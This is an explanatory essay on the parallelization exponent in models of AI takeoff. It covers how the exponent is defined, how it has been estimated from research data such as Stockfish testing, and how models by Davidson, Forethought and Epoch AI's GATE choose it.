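# Diminishing returns to parallel researchers in AI takeoff models

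## What the parallelization exponent measures

Models of AI takeoff describe how fast AI systems might improve once they do AI research themselves. In these models, the parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It usually lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At lower values, the speed less than doubles because researchers repeat or obstruct one another's work. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

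The exponent matters for AI because automation could give a laboratory a million or more researchers, and the exponent determines how much they would speed up its research. The leading companies now employ thousands. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way. Those computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

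### Copies of a factory and copies of an idea

A firm can double its output of computer chips by building a second, identical factory and supplying it with the same materials and equally skilled workers. The economist Charles Jones uses this example in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) to explain why doubling every physical input doubles output. The firm does not have to invent the chip again because both factories can use the same design at once. Economists call things that can be shared this way nonrival.

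The same property makes the copying argument fail when the product is ideas. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second research team could do exactly what the first one did, but a second copy of the same paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, argues that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that people can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them simultaneously and combine the results. So doubling a research team, unlike doubling a factory, isn't certain to double output, or even to increase it. λ summarises in a single number how much output does increase, which is an empirical question.

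### The law of motion

The equation behind most of these models comes from growth economics. In the model that Paul Romer published in 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so an economy that doubled its researchers would grow twice as fast for good. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this kind of prediction, and proposed a modified version. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit the equation to data, write this "Jones law of motion" as:

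**growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ**

- A is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for the quality of software, for example how little computing a system needs to reach a given performance. Its growth rate is the proportional change per year.
- I is research input, meaning whatever the modeller counts as effort: researchers, AI copies or dollars.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.
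- β (beta) is the fishing-out exponent. It gives how quickly further proportional progress gets harder as technology advances.
- λ is the parallelization exponent. One per cent more research input raises the growth rate by about λ per cent.

Romer's model is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1. The symbols vary between authors, so readers have to convert values when moving between works. Jones writes the equation for the amount of new knowledge instead of the growth rate of knowledge and puts an exponent φ on A, so β = 1 − φ. GATE, a takeoff model from Epoch AI, uses φ for β itself.

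The algebra allows λ to exceed 1, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in the way. Takeoff modellers have chosen values from about 0.14 to 0.7, while Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 1.40.

### Effort at one moment and difficulty over time

The exponents β and λ both describe diminishing returns and are easy to confuse. The exponent β describes how past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder, even if one person does all the fishing. The exponent λ describes how much the catch rises, for a given number of fish in the pond, when more people fish the same corner at once.

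Past discoveries also help researchers, who build on them, and Jones's φ measures the net effect of this help and the depletion of ideas. If φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher produces more new knowledge as the stock of knowledge grows, but not enough to keep its *percentage* growth rate constant. β is still positive in that case, so a positive β does not imply that each researcher produces less in absolute terms.

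Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The headcount alone doesn't determine how much harder the problem became, because that also depends on λ. If λ is 1, 18 times as many researchers supply 18 times the effective effort, so further progress became 18 times harder. If λ is 0.4, they supply only about 3.2 times the effort (18^0.4), so it became about 3.2 times harder.

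To separate the effects of λ and β, suppose a field's research input rises tenfold and stays there. The growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 10^λ, regardless of β. As A increases, further progress gets harder and the growth rate falls, returning to its old level once A has multiplied by 10^(λ/β). If λ and β are both 0.4, growth is 2.5 times faster at first, and technology improves tenfold by the time growth slows to its old rate.

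The ratio in that exponent, λ/β, has its own name, the returns to research, or r. In steady growth it has a simple reading. For the growth rate of A to hold constant while input keeps growing, the gain from I^λ has to cancel the drag from A^(−β) exactly, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I. Dividing one by the other gives

**r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I**

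If research input grows by 10 per cent a year and technology by 20 per cent, r is 2.

Takeoff modellers care about r because it determines whether progress accelerates when AI does AI research. Chan and colleagues consider full automation on a fixed stock of computing hardware, where better software lets a developer run proportionally more AI researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to A, and substituting A for I in the law of motion gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ exceeds β (r > 1), each improvement makes the next one come faster, and AI systems that improve AI software produce a software intelligence explosion. When r is below 1, progress slows down.

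The value of r does not determine λ, though. A field with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 has the same r as a field with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.35, but having ten times as many researchers speeds up the first field by a factor of 1.6 and the second by a factor of 5.

### Why researchers step on one another's toes

Jones gives duplicated research as the reason to expect λ below 1, but he presents this as a plausible guess and does not measure it. More recent writing adds two other reasons, coordination overhead and steps that must wait for earlier ones.

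*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999), a study by Jones and Williams of whether economies spend too much or too little on research, defines the phrase "stepping on toes" and distinguishes accidental from deliberate duplication. Two researchers who know nothing of each other may hit on the same improvement in inkjet printing, or several firms may knowingly race for the patent on a faster chip. A single laboratory can stop its own staff from racing one another, but accidents are harder to prevent, and copies of one AI model may be especially prone to them. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that when 30 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another group told to make something impressive, more than half built one of the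 same two kinds of program, although the agents could talk to each other. These agents shared a model and a starting point, and Anthropic expects more variety from agents with different histories. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

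The amount of duplication depends on the task as well as the workers. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The work divided easily while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the core of the Linux operating system, a single very large job. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents did not help. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent met different bugs in the rest. The agents were the same throughout, but within a single project λ was high, fell sharply, and recovered when the work was split in a better way. Trammell calls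 such tools and methods parallelization technology.

Coordination slows research even when nobody duplicates work, since researchers have to agree on who does what, learn each other's results and combine them. Anthropic measured a version of this by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The share of proposed code changes accepted into the common version fell as the teams grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models. At 80 agents, teams using those models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unmerged. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, and only those running the most recent model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got their changes accepted. All the games were bad, so accepted changes are only a loose measure of progress and the experiment gives no value for λ, but it suggests that coordination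 losses depend heavily on the model. The losses can be small where agents hardly depend on one another. In a search for security flaws, a team of 45 coordinating agents used about as many tokens per flaw as agents working separately, when Anthropic counted only the code that both groups had searched.

Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. They can start from identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. If he is right, a λ taken from human research would be too pessimistic about coordination, though it may also be inaccurate because the copies are so similar.

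The remaining cause is that some steps must wait for others. Trammell imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research involves similar waits. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and although more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, they don't shorten the sequence of computations within each one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes much further and treats insight as serial. In its model, AI systems can divide up routine engineering such as code optimisation, but running more copies doesn't speed up the discovery of new architectures and theories. Only faster thinking does. That would put λ near zero for the most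 important part of the research. This result follows from the model's assumptions, however, and Trammell's milder claim that some steps have to wait requires much weaker ones.

### From headcount to pace

Under the law of motion, if A is held fixed, multiplying research input by k multiplies the pace of progress by k^λ.

| Research input, relative to before | Pace at λ = 0.2 | Pace at λ = 0.4 | Pace at λ = 0.7 | Pace at λ = 1 |
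|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4 | 16 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 16 | 250 | 16,000 | 1,000,000 |

The bottom row shows a millionfold increase in research input, so it applies to a laboratory with a million AI researchers only if the laboratory previously had one researcher. If it had a thousand, and the AI researchers are as good and as fast as the people, its input has grown a thousandfold. A year's progress at the old pace would then initially take three months at λ = 0.2, about three weeks at λ = 0.4 and about three days at λ = 0.7, before β starts to slow progress.

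The choice of λ matters more as the workforce grows. The predicted pace is about three times as fast at λ = 0.7 as at λ = 0.2 when the workforce grows tenfold, and a thousand times as fast when it grows a millionfold. Doubling the pace takes 2.7 times as many researchers at λ = 0.7, 5.7 times as many at λ = 0.4, and 32 times as many at λ = 0.2.

Each figure also depends on what the modeller counted as input. If input is measured in dollars, more input means both more researchers and more equipment. If only researchers are counted and computing hardware stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers must share the same chips for their experiments, and this shortage lowers λ unless the model handles it separately. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about r, which is lower for labour alone than for labour, data and computing combined. A λ fitted to research budgets is therefore the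 wrong one to apply to a count of AI copies. The table also assumes that λ stays the same from the first extra researcher to the millionth. Trammell doubts this, as do Chan and colleagues.

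## Estimating the exponent from past research

Measuring λ directly would require multiplying a field's research input overnight and recording how much faster the field then advanced. Historical records contain no such experiment, so economists fit the law of motion to years of data on research and technology. They have to choose a measure of input, a measure of output and a statistical method, and then check whether the data can separate λ from β, which is often not possible.

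### Measuring input and output

It is hard to decide which researchers to count. For a chess program, Erdil and colleagues note, the count could cover only the people working on the best engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count starts lower and can grow much faster, which makes the returns to research look worse. Both counts miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields and growth in the computing power available for experiments. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they could not construct a research series that covered all the work behind it, which included generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Patent counts can mislead because a change in patent law can alter the number of filings while research goes on as before. An input series that moves without any effect on technology produces a very low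 estimate of λ.

The level of technology, A, is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. For whole economies, economists usually infer it from total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The answer can depend heavily on the underlying statistics. China's productivity growth from 1978 is 3.6 per cent a year in one estimate and near zero in another, which starts from a higher figure for output in 1978. Similarly, a new algorithm may save a lot of computing on large problems and very little on small ones, so any single figure for software efficiency is an average over the problems that someone chose to test.

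### Why growth rates give only the ratio

The simplest method estimates r, the ratio of λ to β, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. If both series grow at steady exponential rates, the data can't be used to estimate λ and β separately, because every pair with the right ratio fits equally well. A higher λ means that each year's extra researchers add more to progress, but the proportionally higher β cancels the gain.

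An economist needs data from a period when input and technology did not move together, such as a hiring surge or a funding cut, to choose between such pairs. Suddenly doubling the input would raise the growth rate by 15 per cent if λ were 0.2 and by 62 per cent if it were 0.7. The law has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so estimating them requires at least four observations of A, along with the inputs in between, even if the data are noiseless.

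A long data series can still contain very little information for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if the logarithms of input and technology have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for this purpose is multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the US data that Bloom and colleagues collected, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data have an effective sample size of about three years.

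Dividing growth rates can also give the wrong r. Solving the law of motion for the change between two dates shows why:

**A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × ∫ I(t)^λ dt**, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂.

Progress over a period depends on the sum of I^λ over that period. When λ is small, I^λ barely changes as input grows, so the sum depends mostly on how much time has passed. In the extreme case of λ = 0, research input has no effect on the pace of technological improvement, and the true r is zero. But if input happened to be growing, the shortcut of dividing the growth rates would still give a positive r. The shortcut is exact under steady exponential growth. Otherwise, it works well if input keeps rising and λ is large, but it can be badly wrong if λ is small.

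### Four methods and six fields

Besides the shortcut, Erdil and colleagues describe three methods that can estimate λ itself. A linear regression relates the logarithm of the growth rate to the logarithms of A and I. It fails if technology stands still or declines, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. Measured US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the law of motion and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. It can handle setbacks and sudden jumps, but the modeller has to specify the shocks. Assuming that all researchers share the same luck at a given moment, rather than each having their own, can change the estimate of λ substantially. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance, and use whatever data exist to narrow it.

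They used maximum likelihood for US productivity and for the chess engine Stockfish, and Bayesian methods for four areas of software with little data. The brackets in the table give standard errors for the first two rows and 90 per cent intervals for the others.

| Field | Research input | λ | r | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Researchers, from spending divided by wages | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.25 (0.06, if λ is above 0) | 0.27 |
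| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.83 (0.15) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | Authors of papers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |

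The US estimate of 1.33 is almost useless because its standard error is so large. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. A formal test could not reject λ = 0 either (p = 0.13), so these data don't establish that the number of researchers affected US productivity at all. Anyone who believes that it did, as most economists do, needs other reasons. Erdil and colleagues think an input measure should at least allow λ = 0 to be rejected before anyone uses it for predictions, and they report that often no available measure does.

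Stockfish is the exception. Its developers have tracked the engine's playing strength closely, which gave Erdil and colleagues 255 usable observations. They converted strength into software efficiency, meaning how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing system. Testing varied without closely tracking efficiency, so they could estimate λ separately from β. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a range of about 0.23 to 0.55 at two standard errors either way, and rejected λ = 0 (p = 0.004). The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other is misleading for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value.

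The 0.39 estimate still warrants caution. A model fitted to the first 80 per cent of the data predicted the rest only slightly better than one with λ fixed at zero. Contributors may also run more tests when the engine looks ready for a breakthrough, in which case the prospect of progress would be partly causing the testing. Economists usually handle this with an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research input, but Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a good one. The estimate also measures research input by the number of tests. It implies that doubling the tests raised the pace of progress by about 31 per cent, but the data don't show what doubling the number of programmers would have done. These limits matter for takeoff models because GATE uses the Stockfish figure.

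The estimates of λ in the other four rows are uncertain because each rests on a single average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues' prior for λ had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. For computer vision, one data point cut the ratio between the top and bottom of the range for r from about 1,400 to 3, but the ratio for λ is still about 20. The medians above 1 are therefore weak evidence that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, since the prior already put half its weight above 1. The λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use is similarly weak evidence if it comes from an estimate of this kind.

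The last two columns of the table are easy to mix up. In the forum post *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini presented a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A commenter pointed out that the paper gave r for linear programming as 1.51, although the median in Erdil and colleagues' results was 1.08. Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the growth-rate figures throughout because a simple calculation seemed less vulnerable to a poor choice of model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the Bayesian estimates instead. They argue that the simple calculation depends on the same law of motion, so it shares any faults in the model and adds its own.

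### The average of published estimates

Individual estimates are noisy, so one response is to pool them. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) collected published estimates of how new knowledge responds to research input and analysed why they differ. The average λ was about 0.2, which implies a large loss from working in parallel.

They also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals or researchers favour certain results, so the published average may differ from the average across all studies, including unpublished ones. Estimates also tend to be higher when researchers measure input as labour and lower when they use population, which includes many people who do no research.

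The average of 0.2 may also be too low because of poor data. Random errors in an input series, such as the jumps in patent counts when the law changes, tend to pull a regression estimate towards zero. In Sequeira and Neves's analysis, studies that use instruments, which can correct for such errors, tend to report higher values. This is consistent with data errors lowering the average, but instruments also correct for other problems, and the results don't show how much higher the true value is. The average is not an estimate for AI laboratories, because the studies mostly concern other kinds of research.

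### Estimates for AI research itself

Recent work on AI laboratories estimates r but does not determine λ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models in two ways. One uses a count of papers on language processing and gives a central estimate above 1, with very wide uncertainty. The count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a component of modern language models that owes much to computer vision.

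Ho and Whitfill's other estimate used OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.85 a year, computing power at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so combined input grew at about 1.15 and r comes to about 0.96. They had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, which removes the variation needed to estimate λ.

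Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same approach and list the data still missing. Published estimates of progress in AI software range from a factor of 1.5 a year for the initial training of small models to a factor of 10 a year for the whole development process. With Ho and Whitfill's figure for input, that range alone gives values of r from about 0.35 to 2. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing laboratories spend on running AI models to do research, the input that would grow most after automation. Total research spending is hard to use instead because computing gets cheaper while wages don't, and no standard price index corrects for both.

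### How units change the answer

Changing the measure of input changes λ even when the research stays the same. If a 1 per cent increase in one measure corresponds to a k per cent increase in another, the exponent for the first measure is k times the exponent for the second.

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has a λ of 0.5 for quality-adjusted labour, which counts a researcher with twice the usual productivity as two people. The laboratory hired the best candidates first, so doubling its headcount might raise quality-adjusted labour by only 68 per cent (k = 0.75). Competition for researchers also pushes up wages, so doubling its salary budget might buy only 74 per cent more people (k = 0.8). The exponent is then 0.5 for quality-adjusted labour, 0.375 for headcount and 0.3 for dollars. Both effects are concerns in the literature. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages to adjust for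 rising pay, but Erdil and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one.

Applying the wrong exponent to a large increase in input produces a large error. If input rises a thousandfold, progress becomes 32 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5, 13 times as fast with 0.375, and 8 times as fast with 0.3.

Accounting for computing hardware changes the estimate even more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply λ to a combination of labour and research computing. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest case, computing has two-thirds of the weight and labour has one-third. If the laboratory adds AI researchers without adding chips, a λ of 0.6 for the combination becomes 0.2 for the number of AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to r, which lowers all their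 estimates below 1. The correction depends on how well labour can replace computing, and Cunningham and colleagues describe attempts to measure that as inconclusive.

### From people to AI copies

The dilution of talent is one reason to expect a higher exponent for AI copies than for people. Kirk-Giannini makes this argument in the comments on *Rebooting the singularity*. He imagines a talented researcher called Ava at a leading laboratory and compares making copies of her with hiring the same number of engineers. Every copy is as good as Ava, while new hires come from a limited pool and so get worse on average as the laboratory hires more. In the invented example above, copying would remove the drop from 0.5 to 0.375.

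Kirk-Giannini was defending an estimate of a different parameter, γ, which describes how AI research effort grows with computing power. He thinks γ is about 1, meaning that doubling computing power doubles the effort. In a model with both parameters, the exponent on computing power is γ × λ, so λ could still be well below 1 even if he is right about γ.

The argument about Ava was a reply to a commenter, who had objected that each human researcher brings new ideas and training while AI copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini granted that the copies would start without new ideas, but thought they could retrain and develop some, as human engineers do, and could work on separate tasks. The commenter then accepted that a few copies of Ava might raise output almost in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. The commenter argued that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink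 factory" with shared blind spots, whereas science often advances through disagreement between different people. The commenter also doubted that the number of finished tasks is the right measure, since asking five copies of ChatGPT for research ideas doesn't make the final ideas five times as good.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different steps. Kirk-Giannini's is about how much skilled labour a laboratory gets from each extra worker, and the commenter's is about how much progress that labour produces. Similarity between copies should matter more as their number grows. Suppose copies estimate which of several research directions is best, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1. Averaging the answers of 100 copies is then about as accurate as averaging 9 independent answers, and adding more copies can never make the average more accurate than that of 10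 independent answers. Copies that split up routine work would avoid most of this loss. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has an upper limit.

The other advantage of copies is that they can communicate easily, which Trammell expects to bring a large one-time improvement in how well research divides. Some experimental evidence suggests that sharing helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles produced kernels that ran in 2 to 28 per cent less time than those of agents working independently. This doesn't establish a higher λ, because sharing might help small and large teams equally, which would raise θ and leave λ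 unchanged. A shared history can also hurt performance. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that research agents became more conservative as their sessions grew longer, and that teams did about 10 per cent better when they combined communication with forgetting.

Direct evidence on team size suggests diminishing returns, but it measures task scores, which don't convert into λ. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which teams of one to a hundred agents worked on 24-hour tasks and scores rose by less and less as teams grew. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the scores of AI research agents with a formula based on the logarithm of the number of agents. A logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power, so if the pace of research followed the same pattern, λ would keep falling as teams grew. But the scores have a maximum of 100, so a team near it has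 little room to improve however well its members work together.

Even a perfect estimate from human research might not hold at the scale of an AI takeoff. The US data cover roughly a thirtyfold rise in research input over 66 years, while a takeoff model may apply the same exponent to a thousandfold rise within a few years. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work has, so the historical record may be a poor guide to a laboratory with more AI researchers than it can organise. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that the law of motion itself sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes.

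## Setting the exponent in a takeoff model

Takeoff modellers rarely estimate λ themselves. They choose a value or borrow one from studies of past research. Its effect on the forecast depends on what they count as input and how they set β. Modellers can therefore describe the same research with very different values of λ, or get very different forecasts from the same value.

### Davidson's penalty on research input

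Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents an early detailed model of an AI takeoff, covering software, hardware research, growing spending on computing and partial automation. Davidson raises research input to the power 0.7, which he calls a parallelization penalty, before adding it to a running total that determines how far technology has advanced. As a result, the same amount of work adds less to the total when researchers do it in parallel. One researcher working for ten years contributes 10 units, while ten researchers working for one year contribute about 5.

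The 0.7 was judged rather than measured. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 in a later, simpler model. They write that they know of no good evidence about the parameter, so the change from 0.7 doesn't reflect new data. They refer readers to the notes in the online version of the 2023 model.

### Forethought's condition for acceleration

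Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accounts for stepping on toes only through r, which it illustrates with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, each doubling is quicker than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If the next doubling instead takes six papers, it lasts three months and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time.

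The example assumes that two researchers write twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, two researchers would write about 1.4 papers a month and need 2.1 months for the three papers, slightly longer than the first doubling took. Growth would slow down instead of speeding up, even though papers would be no harder to find than before. In the law of motion, r would fall from 1.7 to 0.85.

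Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which equals λ/β in steady growth. Its best guess from historical data is that r is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because a software intelligence explosion would have to run on fixed hardware. The historical data already reflect diminishing returns to parallel researchers, so an r estimated from them needs no further reduction for λ.

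The growth curves that Forethought draws from r do leave out stepping on toes, as a note to them acknowledges, and this makes both outcomes too abrupt. At r = 0.7, each doubling of software takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Davidson and Houlden use a more general formula:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))**

Here p is the exponent on research labour when computing stays fixed. Setting p to 1 reproduces Forethought's curves. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3, each doubling at r = 0.7 takes only 9 per cent longer than the last. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last if p is 1, and 87 per cent as long if p is 0.3. At this r, if the first doubling takes a month and there is no physical limit, software becomes infinitely good after 2.7 months with p at 1 and after 7.7 months with p at 0.3.

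### Why 0.6 becomes 0.3

Davidson and Houlden apply their λ of 0.6 to a combination of research labour and computing for experiments. They give labour a weight, α, of 0.5, so the exponent on labour alone, p = λα, is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Their r equals λα/β and has a median of 1.2, which implies that β is 0.25.

They arrived at an r of 1.2 without using λ. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and techniques applied after initial training add further gains. They cut it to 1.7, mostly because experiments would have to run on a fixed stock of hardware, and then to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits. Several of these steps are rough guesses, and they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

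Davidson and Houlden call p "less important" than their other parameters, which is true near their median r. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last if p is 0.3, and 7 per cent less if p is 0.6. At r = 3.6, the reductions are 14 and 26 per cent, so p matters much more if r is far from 1.

Another reason p has little influence in their simulation is that they set the initial speed-up separately. When AI first takes over the research, progress speeds up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, which they chose after looking at surveys of researchers and several other estimates. Only one of those estimates uses λ. In it, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and a separate factor covers faster thinking. Changing p in the online version of the model therefore leaves the initial speed-up the same, although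 a different λ ought to change it. The headline result, a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress will happen in one year, assumes this initial speed-up.

### Models that need only the ratio

A modeller who asks only whether progress will accelerate can avoid choosing λ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI systems do per unit of computing on the tasks they can handle, and capability is the share of research tasks they can handle at all. Each has its own version of r, with λ in the numerator and β in the denominator, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Both ratios can be calculated from growth rates, without a separate value for λ.

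Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulated cases. Calculating that percentage doesn't require knowing λ, but the percentage doesn't measure how fast an explosion would be.

Tadepalli also criticises the standard law of motion for treating research as a single quantity. The law implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Choosing a lower λ doesn't remove this implication, because the exponent applies to the total amount of research, after the model counts some number of students as equal to one Radford.

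*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of sectors in which discoveries in one sector help research in others. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

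λ affects the two parts of this result differently. If each sector follows the Jones law and research input responds to technology with fixed exponents, the condition for explosive growth depends on λ and β only through each sector's ratio. Halving both exponents in every sector leaves the condition unchanged. It does change how quickly growth responds to automation, so the six-year date depends on λ itself in a way that the condition does not.

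### GATE's exponent on dollars

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. It measures research input in dollars to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. Its λ for software is 0.14, which is 0.4 (rounded from the Stockfish estimate) times 0.35 (the assumed percentage increase in research labour when spending rises by 1 per cent). With this exponent, a hundredfold increase in the research budget makes progress about 1.9 times as fast.

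GATE's table of software parameters lists a different default for the exponent, 0.0625, which lies outside the table's range of 0.14 to 1. The default and the lower bound have evidently swapped places. The hardware table, based on the same reasoning, has a default of 0.14 and a range of 0.0625 to 1, and the accompanying text gives 0.14 for both software and hardware. The model's scale constant for software, 0.0307, also follows from 0.14, whereas 0.0625 would give 0.173. With an exponent of 0.0625, multiplying the budget by 100 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

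Epoch AI sets φ, the fishing-out exponent, to 0.32 by dividing 0.4 by an r of 1.25, a typical figure for software in Erdil and colleagues' survey. The 0.4 is the exponent for labour, but the model's equation uses the exponent for dollars, which is 0.14. GATE's returns on its research budget are therefore 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, rather than 1.25. The two figures are consistent if 1.25 describes returns to labour, because GATE assumes that labour grows only 0.35 times as fast as spending, and 0.35 × 1.25 is about 0.44.

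The factor of 0.35 is harder to defend after automation. Rising pay limits how many extra people a bigger budget can hire, but a laboratory that relies on AI researchers can buy more computing power instead. If labour rose in proportion to spending, λ would be 0.4, a hundredfold budget would speed up progress 6.3 times, and the ratio would return to 1.25. Epoch AI allows for this at the top of its range, but the default holds 0.35 constant while AI takes over the work. The ratio of 0.44 doesn't rule out accelerating growth in GATE, because hardware and research budgets can also grow in the model.

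### Why 0.14 and 0.7 are not rival estimates

The highest published exponent, Davidson's 0.7, applies to the amount of research that people and AI systems do, while the lowest, GATE's 0.14, applies to the money spent on it. The table shows what each exponent implies for a hundredfold increase in its own input.

| Model | Input | Exponent | Pace after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Research work | 0.7 | 25 times |
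| Davidson and Houlden | Labour and computing combined | 0.6 | 16 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Labour, with computing fixed | 0.3 | 4 times |
| Epoch AI's GATE, before conversion | Research labour | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Dollars | 0.14 | 1.9 times |

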